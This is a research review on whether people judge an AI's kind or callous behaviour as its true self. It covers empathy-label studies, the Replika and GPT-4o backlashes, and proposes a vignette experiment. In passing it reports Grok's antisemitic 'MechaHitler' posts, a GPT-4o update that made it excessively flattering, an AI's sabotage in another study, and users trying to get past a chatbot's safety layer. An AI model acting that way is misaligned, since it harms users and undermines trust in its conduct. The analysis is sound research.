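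The topic was a political opinion, though, so the human ratings have a simpler explanation. About nine in ten Americans support legal medical marijuana, so participants could reasonably guess that a graduate student arguing against it didn't mean it, but they had no such statistics for robots.

Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may see no gap between what a robot does and what it is like inside. If its program determines everything it does, the program is its attitude, and the robot can't have a different one. The facade reading depends on such a gap, because good conduct can hide a bad disposition only if the two can differ. People who see no gap should say that an assistant is being true to itself both when it is kind and when it is callous. Their bias score would be near zero, but not because they thought the assistant had no true self.

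## Whether people believe an AI's kindness is sincere

Participants in Edwards and Edwards's study took a robot's speech as its real opinion, whichever side it argued. People are less willing to believe that an AI's sympathy is sincere. They may suspect that the AI wants something from them (the facade reading) or think that it feels nothing (the emptiness reading). Distrust of an AI's kindness supports inversion only if people think the kindness hides something bad.

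We can separate the two readings by comparing a kind message from an AI with a neutral one. People who think there is nothing behind the kind words should think no worse of the AI than they would after a neutral message, while people who think the words are bait should think worse of it. Asking about the AI's motives is more direct, since people who think the words are bait should suspect hidden motives and people who think there is nothing behind them should deny that the AI has any. Few researchers have done either. Most keep the message the same and change only who participants think wrote it.

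### The same message under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation, and either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply. The researchers labelled each reply as coming from an AI or a person, sometimes incorrectly. Replies written by the AI made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by the AI and the person.

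Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, using only AI-written replies. In the first study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and read a reply that they were told came from either an AI or another participant. Participants found the reply less empathic if they thought an AI had written it. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a different AI model and found a somewhat larger effect.

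Two other studies tested how an AI label affects ratings of advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) used answers to medical questions, and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used advice to a friend facing a break-up. The table shows how much the label lowered empathy ratings, in standard deviations.

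| Study | Participants | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | 0.34 lower |
| Zhao | 272 | 0.47 lower |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 | 0.27 lower |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | No reliable effect |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | 0.21 lower, for emotional empathy only |

These effects are small to moderate. Zhao's participants still gave the AI-labelled replies more than 8 out of 10 for empathy. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, almost a third of recruits could not correctly recall what they had read about the author. The researchers excluded them and repeated the label on every page of the second experiment. The label may matter even less to someone in the middle of a long conversation. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who often use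 AI for emotional support and concluded that the AI's personal, positive language seems to discourage them from remembering that it is a machine.

People who suspect a trick and people who think nobody is there would both rate an AI's reply as less empathetic, so an overall drop in empathy ratings doesn't show which view people hold. Yin and colleagues' results and Reis and colleagues' results fit either view. In Reis and colleagues' study, the AI label also reduced ratings of the advice's reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as it reduced empathy ratings, so participants may simply have thought less of AI advice in general. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no higher than advice attributed to an AI alone, even though the human presumably had feelings.

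### Missing feeling or hidden motive

Ratings of different kinds of empathy are more informative. Psychologists often distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). People who think an AI is empty should doubt that it shares their feelings or cares about them, though they may accept that it understands them. People who think its kindness is a facade should also doubt that it cares, but they have no particular reason to doubt its feelings more than its intentions.

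In Zhao's replication, the AI label reliably lowered ratings of emotional and motivational empathy but not cognitive empathy, and Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in their second study. Either reading could explain the doubts about caring. Festor and colleagues' second experiment fits the emptiness reading slightly better, because the label lowered ratings of emotional empathy (from 3.41 to 3.08 on a five-point scale) but had no reliable effect on motivational empathy.

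That difference is fragile, though. The result for motivational empathy just missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.012). Participants rated emotional empathy partly on whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or situations, and people know that a chatbot has never been through a break-up. All the items were also about how the author "seems", so even a participant who suspected a facade could honestly give it a high score if it was convincing.

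A better test is whether people think an AI's sympathy hides contempt. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 199 American workers how capable of empathy and negative judgement they expected humans and AI systems to be, on scales from 1 to 7. The workers expected much less empathy from AI (2.69, against 6.41 for humans), but also much less negative judgement (3.76, against 6.20). This is what the emptiness reading predicts. If people thought AI was friendly on the surface and hostile underneath, they should have expected little empathy and a lot of judgement.

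Raveendhran and Foulk then tested whether these expectations change how support feels. In one experiment, 600 people imagined that their supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it, and heard the same recorded message of support. Half thought it came from a co-worker and half from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid that the supporter was judging them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger at a support hotline, and people feared the stranger's judgement about as much as the co-worker's.

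Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when people may have imagined a much simpler AI. But the researchers found the same reduction in fear in 2023, when 448 people described a real unpleasant encounter to a person or an AI and got a live reply.

These results count against the facade reading, but they don't establish the emptiness reading. Raveendhran and Foulk point out that they can't tell whether participants thought AI was unable to judge them or just didn't want to. People might see an AI that could despise its users but doesn't as good-natured, which would fit transfer. A facade could also hide something other than contempt. For example, a user could fear that a chatbot is manipulating them without worrying about its opinion of them.

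The label effect is usually explained by a perceived lack of effort, which also doesn't imply a hidden motive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value sympathy partly for the effort it takes to give, whereas an AI's concern is "effortless because it is not concerned at all". This could explain why participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies gave a human's reply less credit if they suspected that an AI had helped to write it. They probably thought the human had made less effort, and had no reason to think the human was malicious.

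But people sometimes think an AI has put effort into its sympathy. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose repeatedly between accurately labelled replies from a human and an AI. In the first three studies, with 152, 196 and 195 participants, people chose the human in 57% to 62% of trials. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more caring, and in the first two studies they also thought those replies took more effort. Perhaps they judged effort by the length and polish of the reply. People who thought AI sympathy was a trap would be unlikely to choose it about four times in ten and then say it comforted them. However, a single reply in a study gives an AI little chance to exploit anyone, so people could still be suspicious of companion apps in particular.

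Two other studies come closer to comparing kind messages with messages that are not kind. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read a message from a man called John, with or without a label saying that he had used AI, and rated how warm he seemed. The label lowered his warmth rating when he was thanking someone (from 5.59 to 4.76) or apologising (from 5.83 to 4.75), but made no reliable difference when he was bragging (4.08 without the label and 4.31 with it). John still seemed a little warmer after an AI-assisted thank-you than after an AI-assisted boast. Participants gave him less credit for the kind message but didn't hold it against him, which is the discounting that the emptiness reading predicts. However, John is a human, and people may suspect him of laziness rather than of anything to do with AI.

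PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports on the other study, which concerned a chatbot's own manner. When the stakes were low, participants trusted a warm chatbot more than one that came across as competent, and took its warmth as a sign of good intentions. The facade reading predicts the opposite. When the stakes were high, they credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency and more capacity for emotion. Suspicion of the warm chatbot could explain this, but so could the researcher's simpler suggestion that people want careful reasoning when lives are at risk.

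### Distrust of AI moral advice

People who receive moral advice may distrust the adviser, the advice or both. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared trust in human and AI advisers in four studies with 2,604 participants. Some advisers gave utilitarian advice, which is based on an action's total consequences and can therefore favour harming one person to save several.

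Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones, whether human or AI. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human, which suggests that their doubts were about the adviser.

People might trust an AI less because they think it has bad aims or because they think it doesn't understand what matters, so lower trust alone doesn't show which they believe. Participants also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, which suggests that they pictured the AI as cold and calculating more than scheming. This fits the second explanation somewhat better, but it is still a guess, because the finding doesn't test why they distrusted the AI.

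In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants again trusted human advisers more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. But they still moved their own moral judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was based on duties and rules. People who thought the AI was trying to manipulate them would have a good reason to resist, but this is only weak evidence against the facade reading because people can be influenced by sources they distrust.

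Distrust of AI advice also seems to fade with experience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes research in which people at first said they would prefer ethical advice from a human, but trusted AI more as they saw more of its advice. This suggests that much of the initial distrust was about competence. Seeing good advice should reassure people who doubted that an AI could give it much more than people who think the AI is pretending, since an AI that was pretending would give good advice too.

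### An enforcer with no ulterior motives

The most direct evidence about motives comes from research on AI in a less intimate role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of an AI that enforces moral rules made by others, such as one a clothing company might use to check that its suppliers don't use forced labour.

In one of their five experiments, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or a human in charge of compliance. On a seven-point scale of ulterior motives, participants gave the AI 3.02 and the human 4.36, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations. They also rated the bank more favourably when it used the AI (5.24 against 4.21), and their beliefs about ulterior motives statistically accounted for part of that difference. If people generally suspected AI of hiding bad motives, the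 AI should have scored at least as high as the human on the ulterior motives scale.

The gap of 1.34 points may exaggerate how much more people trust an AI's motives in general. Participants read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits, which gave a human in the company an obvious reason to overlook violations, while nothing in the story gave the AI one. Still, the AI's score was below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average did not suspect it, even in a story about the temptation to cheat.

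Another experiment, with 601 participants, shows that people can come to suspect an AI. Some participants read that the AI or the human had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines.

| Ulterior motives (1 to 7) | No such record | Record of putting profit first |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.89 | 4.84 |
| Human | 3.64 | 5.34 |

The bad record raised suspicion of the AI by 1.95 points and of the human by 1.70. People therefore seem to think an AI could have ulterior motives. They start by assuming that it has few, and change their minds when they learn that it has behaved badly. This is a problem for a strict version of the emptiness reading, on which there is nothing behind an AI's conduct to suspect. News stories about manipulative chatbots could therefore push people towards the facade reading.

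Even with the bad record, participants were about 0.3 points more willing to buy from the company that used the AI, much as they were without it. Nyilasy and colleagues had expected the record to remove this advantage. They think it remained because the AI still seemed less self-interested than the human. People may also like AI enforcers for other reasons, such as consistency.

The final experiment asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 among those who read about enforcing existing rules and 34.5 among those who read about deciding what the rules should be, so both groups leaned towards the human, but the enforcement group did so only slightly. When they explained their answers, 35% of the enforcement group and 18% of the rule-making group mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives. More of the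 rule-making group said that moral questions need a human (52%, against 33% for enforcement). The main worry about AI was therefore that it lacks something humans have, which fits the emptiness reading much better than the facade reading.

But a compliance system doesn't comfort anyone or call itself a friend. People may think an AI is honest about supplier audits and still distrust its affection. Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a general suspicion of AI motives, but they don't rule out a suspicion limited to AI that seems to care.

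### Suspecting the company

People could direct that kind of suspicion at the company that makes the AI rather than at the AI itself. A slot machine plays cheerful music to keep people betting, but nobody thinks the machine is greedy. A user who sees a companion chatbot this way would call its affection manipulative and might warn friends against it. But they wouldn't think the chatbot had a true self that callous behaviour could reveal, so their bias score could be near zero.

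Participants in the compliance experiments separated the company's motives from the AI's. They read that the company could make more money by relaxing its standards, but still thought the AI had few ulterior motives. Volpato and colleagues' interviews suggest that suspicion of companies may not be prominent among regular users either. Most interviewees said they confided in an AI partly because they had fewer social and privacy worries than they would with people. However, they had all already chosen to use AI for support every week, and anyone who strongly distrusted the companies probably wouldn't have done so.

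People may also fail to distinguish between the company and the AI. When Nyilasy and colleagues' participants read that an AI had put profit first, some may have thought that the AI wanted profit, and others that its owner had set it up that way. Both groups would have given the AI a high score for ulterior motives. After reading about harm that an AI had done, Shank and DeSanti's participants attributed more of the wrongdoing to the AI and no more to the organisation behind it. If people judge kindness in the same way, the company's motive could become part of how they see the chatbot.

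Someone who thinks the chatbot has no motives could still get a negative bias score because they distrust the company. This could happen if they judge what the chatbot really is by the purpose it was built for, as Rose and colleagues' account predicts. To find out why people call an AI's kindness insincere, researchers would have to ask them separately what they think the AI wants, what the company wants, and what the company built the AI to do.

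## Which version people call the real one after an AI changes

The true-self vignettes describe someone who used to behave one way and now behaves another. AI companies create the same situation whenever they update a chatbot that people talk to every day, and some users have said publicly which version was the real one. These reactions are the closest evidence so far to the vignettes with an AI in place of the parent. But they are mostly anecdotal and come from people who chose to post about an AI they cared about, so we can't use them to judge how common a view is.

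### The Replika update

Replika is a companion app made by Luka. Each user talks to a chatbot with its own name, appearance and memories, and in early 2023 subscribers could also engage in erotic role play with it. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that used to take part now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject".

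De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. Some of the increase came from users posting about four times as often overall, but the share of negative posts also rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar change in the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023.

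Many of these users may simply have been angry at losing something they had paid for. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, users linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40, to losing it altogether. The companions were still answering messages, so the users who wrote of losing theirs presumably didn't think the one still answering was the real one.

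On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Its chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

### Experiments on identity loss

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether an update could cause this sense of loss. In one experiment, 320 users of AI companions imagined that a company had updated theirs. Some read that it thought and acted as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and was cold towards them. Half of each group also read that users could return to "the original AI companion". The table shows how much participants expected to mourn the original, on a 100-point scale.

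| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.48 | 16.15 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |

The option to return to the earlier version made people mourn a cold companion less, apparently because they then saw the coldness as less of a break in its identity. This is odd if identity depends only on behaviour, since the companion was equally cold either way. Perhaps participants thought the warm companion still existed and the coldness was temporary.

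When nothing had changed, people mourned nearly twice as much if they had the same option. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option made people suspect a hidden difference between the versions. The wording may also have influenced them, since calling the earlier version "the original" comes close to telling people that it is the real one.

Another experiment tested updates that made the AI more capable. Its 302 participants imagined a companion that either was better at understanding their emotional expressions and staying on topic, or could talk to over 8,000 users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

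| Imagined update | Identity loss | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 18.41 | 13.88 |
| Better at language | 45.69 | 21.42 |
| In love with hundreds of others | 57.24 | 39.97 |

Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, but even improving its language raised identity loss by 27 points. In the first experiment, coldness raised it by 47 points among people who had the option to return. Another study found that superficial changes, such as removing a companion's facial expressions, disrupted its identity less than coldness or the end of erotic role play.

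This resembles the results for bands and nations, where getting worse threatened identity more than getting better did. But the changes here also differ in size. A companion that starts rejecting its user has probably changed more than one that starts following the conversation better. A fair comparison would need a cold companion that turns warm, and none of these experiments included one.

Answering the questions also meant judging whether the AI was still the same one after it changed, which can differ from judging which version is its true self. A user might say that a companion who suddenly understands them is no longer the same one, yet still feel that it has become what it was always meant to be.

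### The companion behind the filter

The explanations that users gave each other come closer to the idea of a true self. Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, studied a Replika forum with 79,000 members. After the update, users taught each other to recognise replies that the company had scripted, which were formal and sometimes sounded like legal notices. They described their companions as "lobotomized" or "heavily drugged". One user told his Replika that he hated its creators, received a stiff reply, and posted the exchange as "Propaganda from Luka". Another asked members not to berate their Replikas for these "nanny messages". Users even advised each other to be gentle and to reassure their companions that the scripts were "not their fault", according to Reissman, in *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*

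These users seem to show a strong form of the good-true-self bias, because they attributed affection to the companion and rejection to the company, Luka. But Luka was also responsible for the affection, since it had fine-tuned the model that flirted with them. In the months before the update, it had advertised erotic role play so heavily that many forum members complained.

The users did have some evidence for the distinction. Replika mixed scripted lines with generated text, and users could tell where a script began by the abrupt change of tone. Rocha argues that chatbots feel most real to users when their writing is informal, personal and emotional, with slang and even typos. So users may use "real" to mean humanlike rather than good. If so, a spontaneous insult with typos should seem more authentic to them than a polite script.

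Users of chatbots other than Replika also believe in a hidden caring persona. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities about companions and chatbots. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the technology it ran on. One user, whose companion had started on ChatGPT, said "now he's running in Kindroid", a rival app. Others tried to transfer a companion's "essence" by copying chat logs and personality descriptions to a new service.

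When users blamed the company for a change, they tended to think the companion was still intact underneath. One user described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". Poonsiriwong and colleagues use the phrase "true self" for what these users thought had survived. The users looked for ways around the restrictions, and some spent a long time trying to bring the old personality back.

Other users thought the companion itself had changed. They mourned the companion they had known and rarely tried to reverse the change, because they thought that companion no longer existed. When a companion seemed to end a relationship, users treated this as its own decision. So even devoted users sometimes accept unwelcome behaviour as the AI's own. The study describes these responses but doesn't count them, so we can't tell which was more common.

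A user who wants to free a loving companion from its safety layer and someone who saw a monster behind Bing's Sydney persona both think the company's restrictions hide the AI's true self. The first believes that self is loving, which fits transfer, while the second believes it is monstrous, which fits inversion.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

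The student made a persistence judgement, that the friend had gone and something else had taken its place. This differs from judging that the friend had turned cold or revealed its true character. The remark is also partly true in a literal sense, because GPT-5 is a different model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who made the same point about a whole "AI family" in GPT-4o. The user wrote that the family would keep all its memories under GPT-5, but "they wouldn't be the same beings". People judging humans also treat memory as less central than moral character, though this user gave a technical reason, that each model is a different neural network.

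Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). None of these words means malicious. They suggest that some users saw a real personality in the old model and nothing much in the new ones. The same person can apparently think one chatbot is empty and believe that another has a soul. Some protesters were also careful not to blame the new model. One wrote that people shouldn't hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy."

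Even among the protesters' posts, only a minority expressed this kind of attachment. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. The English and Japanese comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) vary in a similar way. A Japanese user mourned a model that had felt "warmer", while some English-speaking users complained only about uneven performance.

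The dispute continued after GPT-4o's return. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users' reasons for keeping the model included relationships built over time and doubts about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Many protesters may never have considered which model was the real one.

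### Whose improvement

Someone who had never used Replika could easily see the removal of erotic role play as a moral improvement, since the Italian authority wanted to protect children. OpenAI likewise presented GPT-5 as an advance because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. But users saw a warm partner or friend replaced by a cold one.

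This kind of disagreement is common. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. In 15 of them, the reasons included safety, regulation or rules set by others, such as app stores. Across the 19 occasions that the researchers could measure on Reddit, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% on average straight after the change. Loneliness and suicidal language rose more when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or a form of intimacy.

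If people count whatever they themselves value as part of the true self, transfer predicts that users will see the warm version as the real one, as these users did. It also predicts that outsiders who approve of the restrictions will see the restricted version as truer to the AI's nature, but nothing in these cases shows that they did. The OpenAI employee judged GPT-4o to be badly aligned, which is a view about how good it was, not about which model showed what an AI is really like.

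We also don't know what users say when they welcome a change. Do and colleagues included an event only if it cut off access to the companion or provoked a documented backlash, so they left out popular updates and would have missed any users who said a kinder update had revealed their companion's true self.

### The good version or the first version

Replika users called the warm version the real one, but it was also the version they had met first. The same was true for many users of GPT-4o. Users who simply preferred the original would have protested in the same way, even if they didn't believe that AI is good deep down.

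Nearly all the AI updates that drew protests replaced a version users liked with one they liked less. The vignettes about people don't have this problem, because the caring parent comes first in one version of the story and second in the other.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that it matters which version came first. In the experiment on improvements, better language alone made a companion seem less like itself. In April 2025, an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering caused a backlash, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. If users simply regarded the warmest version as the real one, some should have welcomed it as GPT-4o at its most authentic. However, people may see flattery as a fault, in which case their values explain the backlash equally well.

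People who joined Replika between the update and the March restoration would make a useful comparison, because they met the restricted version first. If they also thought there was a warm companion behind the scripts, familiarity with the earlier version couldn't be the reason. They might have picked up the idea from longtime forum members, though.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory of how familiarity might work with robots that live with people for years, though it draws on research about chatbots. Ru proposes that users form a picture of their particular AI from how they recognise it (its voice and movements), how it usually behaves, and what it is to them (their shared history and routines). After an update, they compare the new version with this picture, giving most weight to the features they most identify with that AI. Under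 this theory, a new voice might matter little if the shared jokes survive, but users would find it much harder to accept several important features changing at once.

On this theory, goodness has no special role. Users of romantic companions call the warm version real because they knew the AI as warm. Someone who had spent a year with a sarcastic companion would reject a gentler version as an impostor, even if they agreed that gentleness is better. If people instead project their values onto the AI's true self, that same user would call the gentler version the real one. Ru presents the theory as a set of predictions and has no data of his own. Most of the cases above fit this theory and transfer equally well.

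Ru also predicts that users will accept a change more easily if they chose it themselves. This could explain some of the anger in August 2025, since Lai concludes that having no choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. Some people who insisted GPT-4o was irreplaceable may have objected mainly to OpenAI replacing it without asking them.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Many Replika companions seemed to turn cold, which is a mild failing. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, changed in a way most people would call evil. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

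Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that gave the bot instructions, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The company had an obvious interest in this tampering explanation, which puts the fault outside the model and implies that the real Grok is harmless.

Many critics instead blamed Musk and xAI for trying to make Grok less "woke". That explanation also blames tampering, and it doesn't require Grok to have any nature of its own. People who see AI virtue as a facade could give a third explanation, that a small change in the instructions had exposed something that was there all along. Some commentators had said something similar about emergent misalignment a few months earlier. Nobody seems to have counted how often people gave each explanation, and opinions of Musk probably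 influenced which one they chose.

Some far-right users celebrated the posts. If people treat whatever they value as the true self, these users should have been the most likely to say that Grok was finally speaking freely. Anyone who found the posts vile would think these users were taking Grok's bad behaviour as its true self, but they would be following the same tendency as a Replika user who believes there is a loving companion behind the filter.

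Remarks by people appalled by the posts would be more informative. These people thought Grok's ordinary behaviour was better, and it also came first, so they would say that "MechaHitler" was not the real Grok whether they favoured the good version or the first one. If many of them had said that it was the real Grok, neither preference could explain why.

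## Studies that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have studied whether people think good or bad changes reveal more of an AI's true self, the way psychologists have with a person's. Searches of the web, preprint servers and PubMed up to December 2026 found no such study.

The closest existing work covers related questions. Ru's theory is about when users judge that a changed AI is still the same one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) studies people's beliefs about the essential nature of language models, but it measures them by the capacities people attribute to the models, such as having intentions or feeling tired, which don't show whether people think that nature is good or bad. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that people might think a perfect robot lacks some hidden property of humans, just as they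 think a perfect copy of a painting lacks some hidden property of the original. But that property belongs to humans in general, so someone could deny it to every robot and still think that one robot is kind deep down and another is cruel.

A direct test would be easy to run, because the vignettes about people need only small changes to work for an AI.

### The basic experiment

Each participant reads about either a human or an AI that changes for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way. The human and AI stories describe the same conduct and the same cause of the change. An AI vignette for a good change could read:

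> Imagine an AI assistant that you have never used. It answers messages for an advice service. It used to be callous towards people in distress, and told them to stop wasting its time. Its developer then gave it a month of further training. Now it is patient with people in distress, and helps them find support.

The version for a bad change reverses the order:

> Imagine an AI assistant that you have never used. It answers messages for an advice service. It used to be patient with people in distress and helped them find support. Its developer then gave it a month of further training. Now it is callous towards people in distress and tells them to stop wasting its time.

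The human versions replace the assistant with "an adviser whom you have never met" and the developer with an employer. In the neutral versions, the assistant or adviser switches from short paragraphs to numbered lists, or the reverse. Participants then give the same 1-to-9 true-self rating as in the studies of people.

A study should use several stories, because the size of the bias depends heavily on the story. In Lee and Feldman's data, it ranged from 0.20 standard deviations for the story about the boss to 1.15 for the one about the alcoholic. Eight stories would be safer than one. Dishonest business practices and discrimination against ethnic minorities have obvious AI counterparts, though alcoholism does not. Some of the stories should involve cruelty or deceit, which distinguish the facade reading from the emptiness reading better than callousness does, and one or two should describe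 the AI becoming more or less accurate.

Each participant should read only one story. In *The AI Double Standard*, sabotage by one AI lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, so a story about a callous assistant could affect answers about the next one. Researchers should randomly assign each person's story and its direction. Lee and Feldman kept the original study's two fixed sets of stories, and the bias score was 1.19 in one and 1.98 in the other. The familiar figure of 1.58 is roughly the average of the two. It is a useful reference point, but a new experiment needs its own human comparison group.

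The table shows the pattern that each position predicts. Only the first row contains real data. The other numbers are illustrations.

| Whose ratings | Good change | Neutral change | Bad change | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Lee and Feldman) | 6.81 | 5.74 | 5.23 | 1.58 |
| AI, transfer at full strength | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| AI, transfer at half strength | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
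| AI, inversion | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| AI, attenuation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| AI, conduct and nature are the same thing | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The last row follows Edwards and Edwards's suggestion about robots. It gives the same score as attenuation, but people who hold this view would give high ratings even to a switch to numbered lists.

An average of zero could also come from two groups with opposite biases, one that takes the AI's good behaviour as its true self and one that takes its bad behaviour that way. These groups are hard to detect when each participant reads only one story, because nobody gives both of the ratings needed to calculate an individual bias score. One solution is to ask participants a week beforehand how conscious and how dangerous they think AI is, group them by their answers, and calculate a bias score for each group.

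### How many people it needs

Suppose researchers want to detect an AI bias score half the size of the human one. The human score would be 1.58 and the AI score 0.79, so the difference between them, called the contrast, would also be 0.79. The number of people needed in each of the four main cells (human or AI, good or bad change) is

n = 4 × σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ Δ²

σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings and Δ is the contrast. The formula includes a 4 because the contrast combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real contrast of size Δ. With a standard deviation of 2.5, n = 4 × 6.25 × 10.5 ÷ 0.624, or about 420 people per cell. The study would need about 1,700 people across the four main cells, or about 2,500 in total if the two neutral cells are the same size.

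| Assumption | People per cell |
|---|---|
| Contrast of 0.79, standard deviation of 2.5 | 420 |
| Standard deviation of 2.2 instead | 326 |
| Standard deviation of 3.0 instead | 606 |
| Contrast of 1.58 instead (AI score of zero) | 105 |
| Contrast of 0.395 instead (AI score a quarter below the human one) | 1,680 |

The size of the contrast is the most important assumption because nobody knows it. The formula squares both the contrast and the standard deviation, but the human data give a fair idea of the standard deviation.

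Lee and Feldman's published standard deviations, 1.37 for good changes and 1.96 for bad ones, are too low for calculating the sample size because they describe each person's average over four stories, and averages vary less than single ratings. A researcher who used them would recruit about 190 people per cell and, if the true standard deviation were 2.5, would have only about a 59% chance of detecting the halved bias. The results for single stories are a better guide. The difference between good and bad changes averaged 0.72 standard deviations across the eight stories, so a difference of 1.58 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.2. Assuming 2.5 leaves some room for people to disagree more about AI than about other people.

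Researchers would also have to recruit more people than they analyse. In their first study of bands and nations, De Freitas and colleagues excluded 86 of 320 recruits for failing comprehension questions. At that rate, an experiment that needs 2,500 usable answers has to start with about 3,400 people.

Adding people does not solve the problem of having few stories. Suppose, as a guess, that the gap between the human and AI scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across stories. With eight stories and 420 people per cell, the chance of detecting the halved bias falls from 90% to about 75%. Spreading the same people over sixteen stories would raise it to about 82%.

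The contrast shows whether people judge AI differently from humans, but the sign of the AI score itself distinguishes transfer from inversion. With 420 people per cell, the margin of error on that score is about plus or minus 0.34 points, so a score of 0.79 would clearly be positive. Attenuation is harder to establish, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as near zero. If they choose anything within half a point of zero, and the true score is exactly zero, a sample of this size would have about a 79% chance of confirming that the score is near zero.

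### Ruling out other explanations

The vignettes can partly separate a preference for the good version from a preference for the original version, which the Replika protests cannot do. People always rate the later version, so if they regard the original as the real one, they will give lower ratings to good and bad changes alike, and the bias score will stay the same.

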